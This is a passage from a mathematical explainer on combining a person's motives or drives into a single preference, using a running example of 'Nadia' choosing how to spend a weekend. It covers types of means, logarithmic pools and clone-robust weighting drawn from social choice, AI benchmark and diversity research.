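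| | First group | Second group | All four drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of x | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6, 5, 5 |
| Values of y | 2, 3 | 2, 7 | 2, 3, 2, 7 |
| Hurwicz score of x | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Hurwicz score of y | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An aggregation method fails a basic consistency test if two groups each prefer x but together prefer y. Majority voting between two options passes, because two groups that each have a majority for x also have one when combined. The test does not apply to the nine drives, because their groups disagreed.

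A person's drives often have unequal weights, which symmetry rules out. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives a version of the theorem without symmetry, in which the mean is f⁻¹(w₁f(x₁) + … + wₙf(xₙ)) for positive weights that add up to 1. This version replaces the replacement condition with *bisymmetry*. For a square grid with Nadia's three drives as the rows and three weekends as the columns, bisymmetry requires the same final number whether the modeller first combines the drives within each weekend or the weekends for each drive, and then combines the three results.

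The theorem leaves the choice of f open, but the scale of the utilities can determine it. Often the zero point and the unit of a drive's utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius. Suppose two drives get 9 and 1 from one option and 4 and 4 from another. The second option has the higher geometric mean, 4 against 3. If the modeller adds 10 to every number, the first option has the higher geometric mean, about 14.5 against 14. *Aggregation functions for decision making* reports that the arithmetic mean is the only mean of this kind that is meaningful on such scales. The Nash solution avoids the problem because it measures gains from a disagreement point, which supplies a zero.

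### Merged drives and risk

The arithmetic mean has another advantage when the options include lotteries. Suppose Achievement and Rest each value a plan by the number of hours they get. One plan gives Achievement 9 hours and Rest 3, and another gives Achievement 3 and Rest 9. If the two drives are merged using the geometric mean, the merged drive values each plan at √27, or about 5.2. If Nadia tosses a coin between the plans, each drive gets 6 hours on average, so the merged drive values the toss at 6 and prefers it to either plan. An expected-utility maximiser can't have that preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss is halfway between the utilities of its two results.

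The modeller could instead apply the geometric mean to each result before taking the expected value. The coin toss is then worth 5.2, and the merged drive does maximise expected utility. But suppose a third plan gives each drive 5.5 hours and wastes the remaining hour on travel. The merged drive chooses this plan, since 5.5 is more than 5.2, although Achievement and Rest would both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 6 hours.

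The arithmetic mean, weighted or not, avoids both problems because averaging over the drives first gives the same answer as averaging over the lottery's outcomes first. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is the only way to merge drives that avoids both problems in general. Other methods avoid them only in special cases, such as choices that involve no risk, where any f gives the merged drive an ordinary ranking.

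Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks this is a reason to look beyond expected utility. His example is two people who share cakes and each care only about how many they get, but Nadia's 12 free hours raise the same issue. If Achievement and Rest merge into a weighted sum, the drive with more weight gets all 12 hours. If the weights are equal, the merged drive ranks every division of the hours equally, and the smallest incentive would move every hour from one drive to the other. Achievement and Rest might want the merged drive to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't represent that value.

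Ngo wants a *scale-free* theory, one that describes agents the same way at every level, from a person's drives to companies and civilisations. He suggests that an agent's parts should agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of merging their utilities. For example, when two people share a cake by having one cut and the other choose, neither has to trust what the other claims to want.

Critics answer that the example depends on linear utilities. If each drive's utility is the square root of its hours, an equally weighted sum gives 6 hours to each, and giving Achievement 1% more weight shifts only about four minutes to it. They also argue that parts which agree on an efficient deal will still maximise some weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo replies that this assumes honest bargaining. In practice, each part has a reason to exaggerate how much it would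 lose, and a part that learns it will get nothing has a reason to break the deal.

His reply is more convincing for people, who can lie about their utilities, than for a list of drives whose utilities the modeller writes down. His point about fairness still applies to the list. No weighted sum of linear utilities can represent a person who wants some rest and some achievement every week, so the modeller needs either curved utilities or a different rule.

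Jan Kulveit has a similar aim in *Hierarchical Agency*. He wants a mathematical theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object, and knows of no good one. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, such as a whole that gains at the expense of its parts.

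### Drives as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, on the view that an agent tends to bring about the outcomes it predicts. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability because developers train most language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

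To combine agents, they use a *logarithmic pool*. Each agent i has a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of outcome o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and also a weighted arithmetic mean of the utilities, since those are logarithms. If any agent with positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, it vetoes that outcome.

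Their Lemma 13 gives conditions under which splitting an agent leaves the pool unchanged. The parts' weights must add up to the original weight, and pooling the parts alone, in proportion to those weights, must reproduce the original agent.

One of Nadia's Sundays, when her drives are milder than on Saturday, serves as an example. The probabilities are easiest to write as odds, where 4 : 2 : 1 means 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

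| Drive | Weight | Odds of Work, Friends, Stay in | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1/2 | 4 : 2 : 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| Company | 1/2 | 1 : 8 : 4 | 8%, 62%, 31% |
| Pool | 1 | 1 : 2 : 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% |

The modeller splits Achievement into Money, with odds of 8 : 1 : 1, and Mastery, with odds of 2 : 4 : 1, and gives each a weight of 1/4. Multiplying their odds gives 16 : 4 : 1, and taking square roots gives 4 : 2 : 1, which are Achievement's original odds. The pool therefore stays at 25%, 50% and 25%. If the modeller instead gives Money, Mastery and Company a weight of 1/3 each, the chance of Work rises from 25% to 35%.

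The lemma is the replacement condition applied to probabilities, so the type of mean matters here too. If a modeller merges Money and Mastery by averaging their probabilities, the resulting Achievement drive is slightly different, and the pool becomes 24%, 53% and 23%.

We can turn Nadia's utilities for her Saturday into probabilities by letting each extra point of utility double a drive's probability for an option. The table shows how each change in how her drives are divided affects the pool, as percentages for Work, Friends and Stay in.

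| Division | Every entry has equal weight | Total weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 15, 61, 24 | 15, 61, 24 |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | 51, 36, 13 | 15, 61, 24 |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 46, 38, 16 | 13, 60, 27 |
| Component split (Money, Mastery) | 19, 54, 27 | 6, 63, 31 |
| Merger of Company and Rest, averaging | 51, 36, 13 | 15, 61, 24 |
| Merger of Company and Rest, adding | 9, 73, 18 | 1, 79, 20 |

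Keeping the total weights the same is enough to preserve the result for exact duplicates and for the averaged merger. The component split still changes the result, for the same reason as under a weighted sum. The modeller has divided both the utilities and the weight. Doubling both parts' utilities, to (12, 0, 0) and (8, 4, 0), restores the original result.

### Any number of parts

A modeller can't identify a person's real drives just by finding parts that pool to the observed behaviour, because many different sets of parts do. Theorem 11 shows that if every outcome has positive probability, an agent can be the pool of any number of parts greater than one, all different from one another and from the whole. The modeller can even choose the weights beforehand, provided at least two are positive.

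The proof works by choosing all but one of the parts almost freely and then solving for the last. With two equally weighted parts, the last part's odds are the whole's odds squared, divided by the chosen part's odds. On Sunday, Nadia's behaviour has odds of 1 : 2 : 1. If the modeller chooses a recluse with odds of 1 : 1 : 4 as one part, the other must have odds of 4 : 16 : 1, which means it sees friends 76% of the time. Together, these two parts give the same odds for Sunday as Achievement and Company.

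Theorem 12 shows that the modeller can even fix some of the parts in advance and still recover the whole by adding at least two more. Someone convinced that everyone has a drive for revenge could therefore include one in a model of Nadia, give it a positive weight, and reproduce her behaviour exactly.

Lee and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, because people seem to have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. But it also means that no one can tell from a person's choice probabilities alone how many drives the person has or what they are. A modeller would need other evidence, such as how the choices change when something affects only one suspected drive.

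### When the whole gains and its parts lose

Lee and colleagues also ask whether an agent benefits from joining a pool. Its gain is its expected log-probability when the pool determines the outcome, minus its expected log-probability when it acts alone:

gain of agent i = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

When an agent in this model acts alone, it brings about each outcome with the probability it assigns to that outcome, so it doesn't always produce its favourite. It can therefore gain from a pool that produces its favourite more reliably than it would alone.

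Two drives can both gain in this way. Suppose each gives 89.9% probability to a quiet dinner, 10% to a temptation of its own, and 0.1% to the other's temptation. The 0.1% makes both temptations unlikely in the pool, which produces the dinner about 98% of the time, and both drives gain. Lee and colleagues prove that two different drives can't both gain when there are only two outcomes, and that the members of a group can never all gain if the group simply averages their probabilities. That average is more uncertain than the members typically are, but a member gains only from a pool that is less uncertain than it is.

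Theorem 14 shows that an agent's gain need not extend to its parts. Suppose Achievement, with its Sunday odds of 4 : 2 : 1, joins with equal weight a drive called Duty, which has odds of 64 : 8 : 1. The pool has odds of 16 : 4 : 1, which makes Work 76% likely. The table gives the gains for Achievement and the same two parts as before, using base-2 logarithms.

| Drive | Chance of Work acting alone | Chance of Work in the pool | Gain |
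|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 57% | 76% | +0.29 |
| Money | 80% | 76% | −0.11 |
| Mastery | 29% | 76% | −0.29 |

Achievement gains because Work, its favourite option, becomes more likely. Mastery loses because it prefers seeing friends, and Money loses because on its own it would have made Work even more likely. The split satisfies Lemma 13, so Nadia behaves the same whether the modeller lists one drive or two. But whether this side of her gains from joining Duty depends entirely on how the modeller divides it.

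The proof of the theorem uses a more extreme version of the same idea. It gives one part a tiny probability for an outcome that the pool often produces, and adjusts the other part to compensate, so that the two still pool to the original. As that probability approaches zero, the first part's loss grows without limit. A split can therefore turn a group in which every member gains into one in which some member doesn't, even though the group's behaviour stays the same. This is the kind of conflict between levels that Kulveit wants a theory to describe.

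Exact duplication does not cause this problem. If the copies share the original's weight, the pool stays the same and each copy gains as much as the original did. Small differences between the copies are also harmless if the original drive already gains. For example, if the modeller splits Achievement into two near-duplicates that choose Work 59% and 55% of the time, both still gain about 0.28 from joining Duty.

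Theorem 55 shows that copying a person several times and altering each copy slightly doesn't produce a group in which everybody gains. When the alterations are small, the weighted gains of the copies cancel out to a first approximation, so they can't all be positive. (The theorem doesn't cover the case where every gain is zero to that approximation.) For example, Nadia's Sunday self, who sees friends half the time, could be split into one part that would see them 52% of the time and another that would see them 48% of the time. The first part would lose 0.027 and the second would gain 0.021. Larger differences can still allow every part to gain, as they did for the two drives with the quiet dinner.

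Lee and colleagues apply the model to language models, where users have found that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. In their account, if a benevolent part gains weight while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, something else must change to compensate, and this may be an increase in the weight of an opposing part. But their account starts from a given list of parts. By Theorem 11, the same model has infinitely many such lists, and which parts oppose the benevolent one depends on the list.

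The paper presents the theory as a baseline for reasoning and does not claim to have identified the parts of any real model. The parts needn't make sense to a human or match any circuit or persona inside a trained network, and "persona" is only a convenient name for a component of the mathematics. The paper also doesn't test the theory on people. It uses desires to eat, sleep and play as illustrations, but gives no evidence that human motives combine by a logarithmic pool.

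## Discounting drives that resemble one another

Additive weights stop exact duplicates from gaining influence if the modeller knows which entries are duplicates. With near-duplicates, the modeller must also decide how much weight the drives should share. One proposal is to calculate the weights from the distance between every pair of drives, so that only drives close together share weight.

A simple measure of the distance between two drives in Nadia's table is the largest gap between their utilities for any option, divided by 10. Achievement (10, 2, 0) and Recognition (9, 2, 1) never differ by more than one point, so their distance is 0.1. Company and Rest are 0.7 apart, and every other pair is at least 0.9 apart.

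### The jump at a threshold

The simplest way to use these distances is to choose a threshold, merge all drives no further apart than that, and give each merged group the weight of one drive. With a threshold of 0.1, Achievement and Recognition share one weight. Nadia's totals are 10.5, 17 and 13.5, so she sees her friends. If Recognition gets 8.9 from work instead of 9, its distance from Achievement is 0.11, and both drives keep their full weight. The totals become 19.9, 19 and 14, so a change of 0.1 in one drive's utility makes Nadia go to work instead. Tideman rejected his two-stage voting rule because of a similar jump.

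Thresholds also fail to sort drives into clear groups. If the threshold is 0.1 and three drives sit at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 on a line, the middle drive is close enough to merge with either neighbour, but the outer two are too far apart to merge with each other. If the modeller merges all three anyway, the same rule could put Achievement and Rest in one group, given a long enough chain of drives between them. Otherwise, the modeller has to decide which neighbour the middle drive belongs with.

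Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, make this argument about social media, where a campaign can post thousands of variations on one claim. These range from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments, so no threshold reliably separates copies from independent posts.

### Conditions on the weights

The alternative is to let the weights change gradually with distance. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) set out conditions for this in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They had in mind benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark with many similar tasks favours models that are good at that kind of task. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer later extended the approach to posts in a news feed, where a post's weight is its chance of appearing. Neither paper discusses a person's drives,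 so applying their methods to Nadia is an analogy. The analogy with benchmarks is fairly close, because the tasks act as voters and the models are the options.

A *weighting function* takes a list of drives and the distances between them and returns weights that add up to 1. The conditions below are restated for drives.

- *Positivity*: every drive gets some weight.
- *Symmetry*: if rearranging the drives leaves all the distances the same, drives that change places have the same weight.
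- *Continuity*: drives that are close together get similar weights, and moving the drives slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- *Locality*: adding a drive very close to an existing one hardly affects drives at least a distance α away from it, where the modeller chooses α.

Equal weights violate locality, because adding a fourth drive cuts each existing drive's share from 1/3 to 1/4, no matter how closely the new drive resembles one of the others. Merging drives when their similarity reaches a threshold violates continuity.

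A modeller might also want near-copies to have, in total, almost exactly the weight of one drive. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with treating similar drives alike. Suppose three drives, Achievement, Success and Triumph, are close together and Rest is far from them. If Success and Triumph are almost identical and Achievement is slightly different, Success and Triumph should count as roughly one drive. Rest gets about 1/2, Achievement about 1/4, and Success and Triumph about 1/8 each. If all the distances within the trio shrink, but Success and Triumph stay much closer to each other than to Achievement, Achievement still has twice the weight of a drive that is nearly the same as it. If the three had been equally far apart, symmetry would have given them 1/6 each. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up the fixed total and use locality to protect only the more distant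 drives.

### Averaging over thresholds

Berriaud and colleagues propose using every threshold up to α instead of choosing one. At each threshold, the modeller links every pair of drives that are no further apart than that distance. Two drives belong to the same class if they are linked to each other and to the same other drives. Every class gets equal weight, which its members share equally. A drive's final weight is its average weight over all the thresholds.

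Suppose three drives sit at 0, 0.1 and 1 on a line, and the radii run uniformly from 0 to 0.5.

| Radius | Share of the radii | Classes | Weight of the close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 20% | Three single drives | 2/3 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 80% | The close pair; the distant drive | 1/2 |

The two close drives get 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.533 together, or 0.267 each, and the distant drive gets 0.467. The close drives would get 0.667 together under equal weights and 0.5 if they were exact duplicates. If they are a distance x apart, with x no more than 0.5, they get 1/2 + x/3 together, so their combined weight rises continuously as they move apart.

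Any rule the modeller uses in place of equal class weights gives 0.533 in this example if it meets the symmetry and locality conditions set by Berriaud and colleagues. This follows from a lemma they prove, which applies when the drives form separate groups and each drive is linked to all the others in its group, as is the case here at every radius.

When drives form a chain, their weights depend on the choice of rule. Suppose the drives are at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. At radii from 0.3 to 0.5, the middle drive is linked to both others, but they are not linked to each other. No two drives have the same links, so each gets 1/3, as if all three were unrelated. Berriaud and colleagues also describe a version in which each drive spreads its weight evenly over itself and its neighbours, which gives the middle drive 0.378 and the others 0.311 each. This seems wrong for a list of motives, since the middle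 drive gets the most weight even though it most resembles the rest.

Removing a drive can also lower the weight of a similar one. Suppose there are seven drives, three at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and four that are each far from all other drives. Each of the seven has a weight of 1/7, or 0.143. If the modeller deletes the drive at 0.5, the drives at 0 and 0.25 form one class at half of the radii, and the weight of each falls to 0.133. Berriaud and colleagues prove that at a fixed radius, every rule of this kind has a case where deleting one item lowers another's weight.

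### What extra copies can gain

Under equal weights, a motive's share approaches 1 as the modeller adds more names for it. Averaging over radii limits the gain. Suppose the original list has n drives and the modeller adds variants of one of them, all within a distance ρ of it. With uniform radii, the drive and its variants together get at most

(the original weight of all drives closer than α) + 2n²ρ/α.

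The formula includes the variants' spread but not their number, so getting past the limit would require adding drives that really differ from the original.

The bound is loose. For original drives at 0 and 1, variants up to 0.1 away and α = 0.5, it gives 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, although no weight can exceed 1. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit when all the variants lie between 0 and 0.1. At radii of 0.1 or more, they form a single class with the original drive at 0, and that class gets 1/2. At smaller radii, they could get a weight of at most 1. Their total therefore never exceeds 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6, however many variants there are.

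The next table applies the method to Nadia's Saturday, with α = 0.5 and the distance defined above. Totals are weighted averages of utility.

| Division | Weights | Work, Friends, Stay in | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 1/3 each | 3.67, 5.67, 4.33 | Friends |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | 1/6 for each copy, 1/3 for the others | 3.67, 5.67, 4.33 | Friends |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 0.183 for Achievement and Recognition, 0.317 for the others | 3.80, 5.48, 4.30 | Friends |
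| Component split (Money, Mastery) | 0.2 for each part, 0.3 for the others | 2.30, 4.90, 3.90 | Friends |
| Merger of Company and Rest, adding | 1/2 each | 5.50, 8.50, 6.50 | Friends |
| Merger of Company and Rest, averaging | 1/2 each | 5.25, 4.75, 3.25 | Work |

The method handles both kinds of duplicate well but mishandles the component split. Money and Mastery are only 0.2 apart, so they share weight even though each already has only part of Achievement's utilities. As a result, the contribution of Achievement's side to Work falls from 3.33 to 2. Friends still wins because this error happens to favour it. The method also fails to correct the averaged merger, because the distance between Achievement and Leisure does not indicate how many drives Leisure replaced.

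### Weights from the surrounding space

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's earlier construction treats every point in the space around the drives as a voter that splits one vote equally among the drives within a fixed radius. With drives at 0, 0.1 and 1 and a radius of 0.25, the close pair receives votes from a stretch of length 0.6, and the distant drive from a stretch of length 0.5. The pair together gets 0.6/1.1, or 0.545, of the votes.

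This construction makes it easy to explain a drive's weight. The drive at 0 has a weight of 0.273, of which 0.091 comes from voters who can reach only that drive and 0.182 from voters it shares with its neighbour. A modeller could tell Nadia which drives reduced Achievement's weight, and by how much.

However, the result depends on the space the drives lie in as well as on the distances between them. If the same three drives lie in a plane instead of on a line, the pair's share rises to 0.556. The proof of symmetry also requires ordinary Euclidean distance, and exact calculation is probably impractical for long lists. Averaging over radii avoids all three problems because it uses only the distances between the drives.

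Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, also calculate weights from the surrounding space, but they weight options rather than voters. They study a common way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a score to each answer. They prove that under the standard method, adding a near-copy of one answer can change the scores substantially, however close the copy is. In their alternative, an answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They prove that with these weights, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the scores very little.

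Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed about the same. They designed the experiment to show that the problem can occur, and they do not claim to know how common it is in real data.

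Their method protects a group of near-copies as a whole but can divide the weight within the group very unevenly. In one of their examples, three answers lie at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy of that answer is added, the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to this uneven division and to the method's dependence on where the boundary of the space is set. The next table applies this method and the others to drives, and shows both problems.

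| Method | Drive at 0 | Drive at 0.1 | Drive at 1 | Close pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Merging below 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Averaging over radii up to 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| Voters within 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Nearest share of a line from 0 to 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| Nearest share of a line from −1 to 2 | 0.350 | 0.167 | 0.483 | 0.517 |

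Lengthening the line reverses which of the two close drives has more weight, and this reversal could decide the choice when an option serves only one of them.

### The effective number of drives

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, since six kinds of barnacle are less varied than six very different animals. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, give a formula for the *effective number* of species in a community. It uses each species' share of the population, pᵢ, and a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. At *order 2*, one of several versions, the effective number is

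1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

The sum is the expected similarity of two individuals drawn at random. For drives, the weights take the place of population shares.

Suppose three drives each have a weight of 1/3. Two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. Drawing two drives at random, with replacement, gives nine equally likely ordered pairs. Three pair a drive with itself (similarity 1), two pair the similar drives with each other (0.9), and four pair unlike drives (0). The expected similarity is (3 + 1.8)/9 = 4.8/9, and the effective number of drives is its reciprocal, 9/4.8 = 1.875. Three completely different drives would have an effective number of 3.

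If the two similar drives were exact duplicates, the effective number would be 1.8 instead of 2, because the formula takes the weights as given and the duplicated motive holds two thirds of the total. Two unlike drives with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 also count as 1.8. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the list of three counts as exactly 2. The effective number measures how varied the list is but does not correct the weights.

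The effective number also depends on the order, which sets how much weight the formula gives to rare species. For the same three drives, it falls from 2.05 at order 0 to 1.58 at order infinity, where only the drive whose motive is most strongly represented affects the result.

The more alike the new species are, the less splitting a species changes the formula's result. Leinster and Cobbold take a community with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and split the largest species into two equal ones. If they treat the new species as having nothing in common, the effective number of species at order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. With a similarity of 0.9 it rises only to 1.75, and if the new species are identical it doesn't change.

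A modeller could also choose the weights that make the effective number as large as possible. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* points out that equal shares do not generally do this. For the three drives above, weights of 0.256, 0.256 and 0.487 raise the order-2 number from 1.875 to 2.05. But this method can violate positivity. Suppose drive B has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The method then gives A and C weights of 1/2 each and B a weight of 0.

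### Choosing the distance

These methods require deciding how far apart the drives are instead of how many to list. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance outside the scope of their work, and the later paper's only requirement is that the choice be transparent and agreed. This is still some progress, because a small error in a distance has a small effect on the weights, whereas listing a drive twice under equal weights can nearly double its share.

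The scale α must also be chosen, and its effect is not obvious. For drives at 0, 0.1 and 1, the close pair's total changes with α as follows.

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the close pair | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.533 | 0.600 | Close to 0.667 |

The weights are almost equal when α is very small, because the method finds no near-duplicates, and when α is very large, because all three drives count as near-duplicates of one another. Berriaud and Wattenhofer similarly note that equal weights in a benchmark could mean that the tasks are all different, all similar or arranged symmetrically. When Recognition is listed, Nadia goes to work if α is below about 0.11 and stays with her friends if α is 0.5.

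The distance may also depend on which options are available. Suppose Nadia could also go to an awards dinner, which scores 1 on Achievement, 4 on Company, 3 on Rest and 9 on Recognition. The largest gap between Achievement and Recognition is now 8 points, so their distance rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and they no longer share any weight. With equal weights, Work scores 5, Friends 4.75, the dinner 4.25 and Stay in 3.5. Adding the dinner changes the choice from Friends to Work, even though Nadia doesn't go to the dinner. The rule that deletes exact duplicates and then averages has the same fault.

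A modeller can avoid this by measuring the distance once, over a wide range of options that Nadia might face. But someone must choose the range. If the distance is the largest gap, a wide enough range will put nearly every pair of drives far apart. An average gap would be less sensitive to one unusual option, but it would depend on how many options of each kind the modeller included.

One could also compare the drives' meanings, and the sorting data of Talevich and colleagues would suit this. But motives with related meanings, such as speed and accuracy, can favour opposite actions, and sharing weight between them would weaken both sides of a real conflict.

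Leinster and Cobbold expect the objection that similarity is subjective and reply that diversity is too. Two strains of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium* look almost identical if a biologist compares their whole genomes, but quite different if the comparison covers only the part that determines how the immune system recognises them. Both comparisons are correct, but for different questions. This reply works well for someone describing a community, but it helps a modeller less, because Nadia has only one Saturday and the choice of similarity measure can change where she spends it.

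### Whether duplicates deserve to count

Two drives may favour the same options and still be separate reasons for choosing them. Suppose Nadia has no wish for recognition but wants to pay off a debt, and this drive, Debt, has the same utilities that Recognition had, (9, 2, 1). In the original case, if Recognition was largely another name for Achievement, the two should share most of their weight, and Nadia should see her friends. But if Debt gives her a further reason to work, it should get full weight. The totals are then 20, 19 and 14, and she should go to work.

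Debt is exactly as far from each of the other drives as Recognition was, so any weighting function that uses only these distances must treat the two cases alike. If Nadia does have the two sources of motivation that the finer description lists, the discount removes some of their real strength.

Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with posts. In a small simulation, a feed contained six similar posts from independent users, and an attacker added twenty variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's campaign took close to half the feed. Averaging over radii cut its share to about that of a few independent posts, but also reduced the share of the six genuine posts. They conclude that any protection of this kind will penalise genuine agreement that can't be told apart from copying by the distance used.

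That drawback may be acceptable for a news feed under attack. It is harder to justify with drives, because nobody is adding duplicates to the list to influence Nadia's Saturday. Duplicates usually come from the modeller's wording or from the way Nadia describes herself, and the modeller can often ask her about them.

A defender of the discount can reply that the distances should correct only for repetition, and that the modeller should then multiply each drive's weight by a separate measure of its strength. Berriaud and colleagues divide the work similarly, leaving the quality and relevance of posts to a later stage of ranking. The reply works when one drive is simply stronger than another. If Company is twice as strong as Rest, the modeller doubles Company's weight, and the distances need not reflect the difference.

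The discount fails for Debt because it treats a separate motive as partly a repeat of Achievement. After the discount, Achievement and Debt have a weight of 0.183 each, while Company and Rest have 0.317 each. To restore full weights, the modeller would have to multiply both Achievement and Debt by 1.73, which reverses the discount, although neither is stronger than Company or Rest. The modeller would also have to know that Debt was a separate motive, and the distances were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

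The reply also fails when the measure of strength already accounts for repetition. For example, weights fitted to Nadia's choices might give Achievement and Recognition 0.5 each and the other drives 1 each. Multiplying these by the similarity weights discounts Achievement and Recognition a second time, so their combined weight is 58% of Company's.

Component splits cause a third failure. When Achievement has a strength of 2 and the other drives have a strength of 1, Nadia goes to work. If Achievement is then split into Money and Mastery, each part must keep the strength of 2. The similarity weights are 0.2 for each part and 0.3 for the other drives, so the totals become 4.3 for Work and 5.3 for Friends. Nadia sees her friends instead, even though the modeller recorded every strength correctly.

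To decide whether Debt deserves its own weight, the modeller could ask Nadia whether she would feel less drawn to work if somebody paid off the debt. If she would, even though her wish to achieve something stayed the same, the debt is an additional reason to work. If she would feel just as drawn to work, "debt" is probably another name for a motive already on the list.
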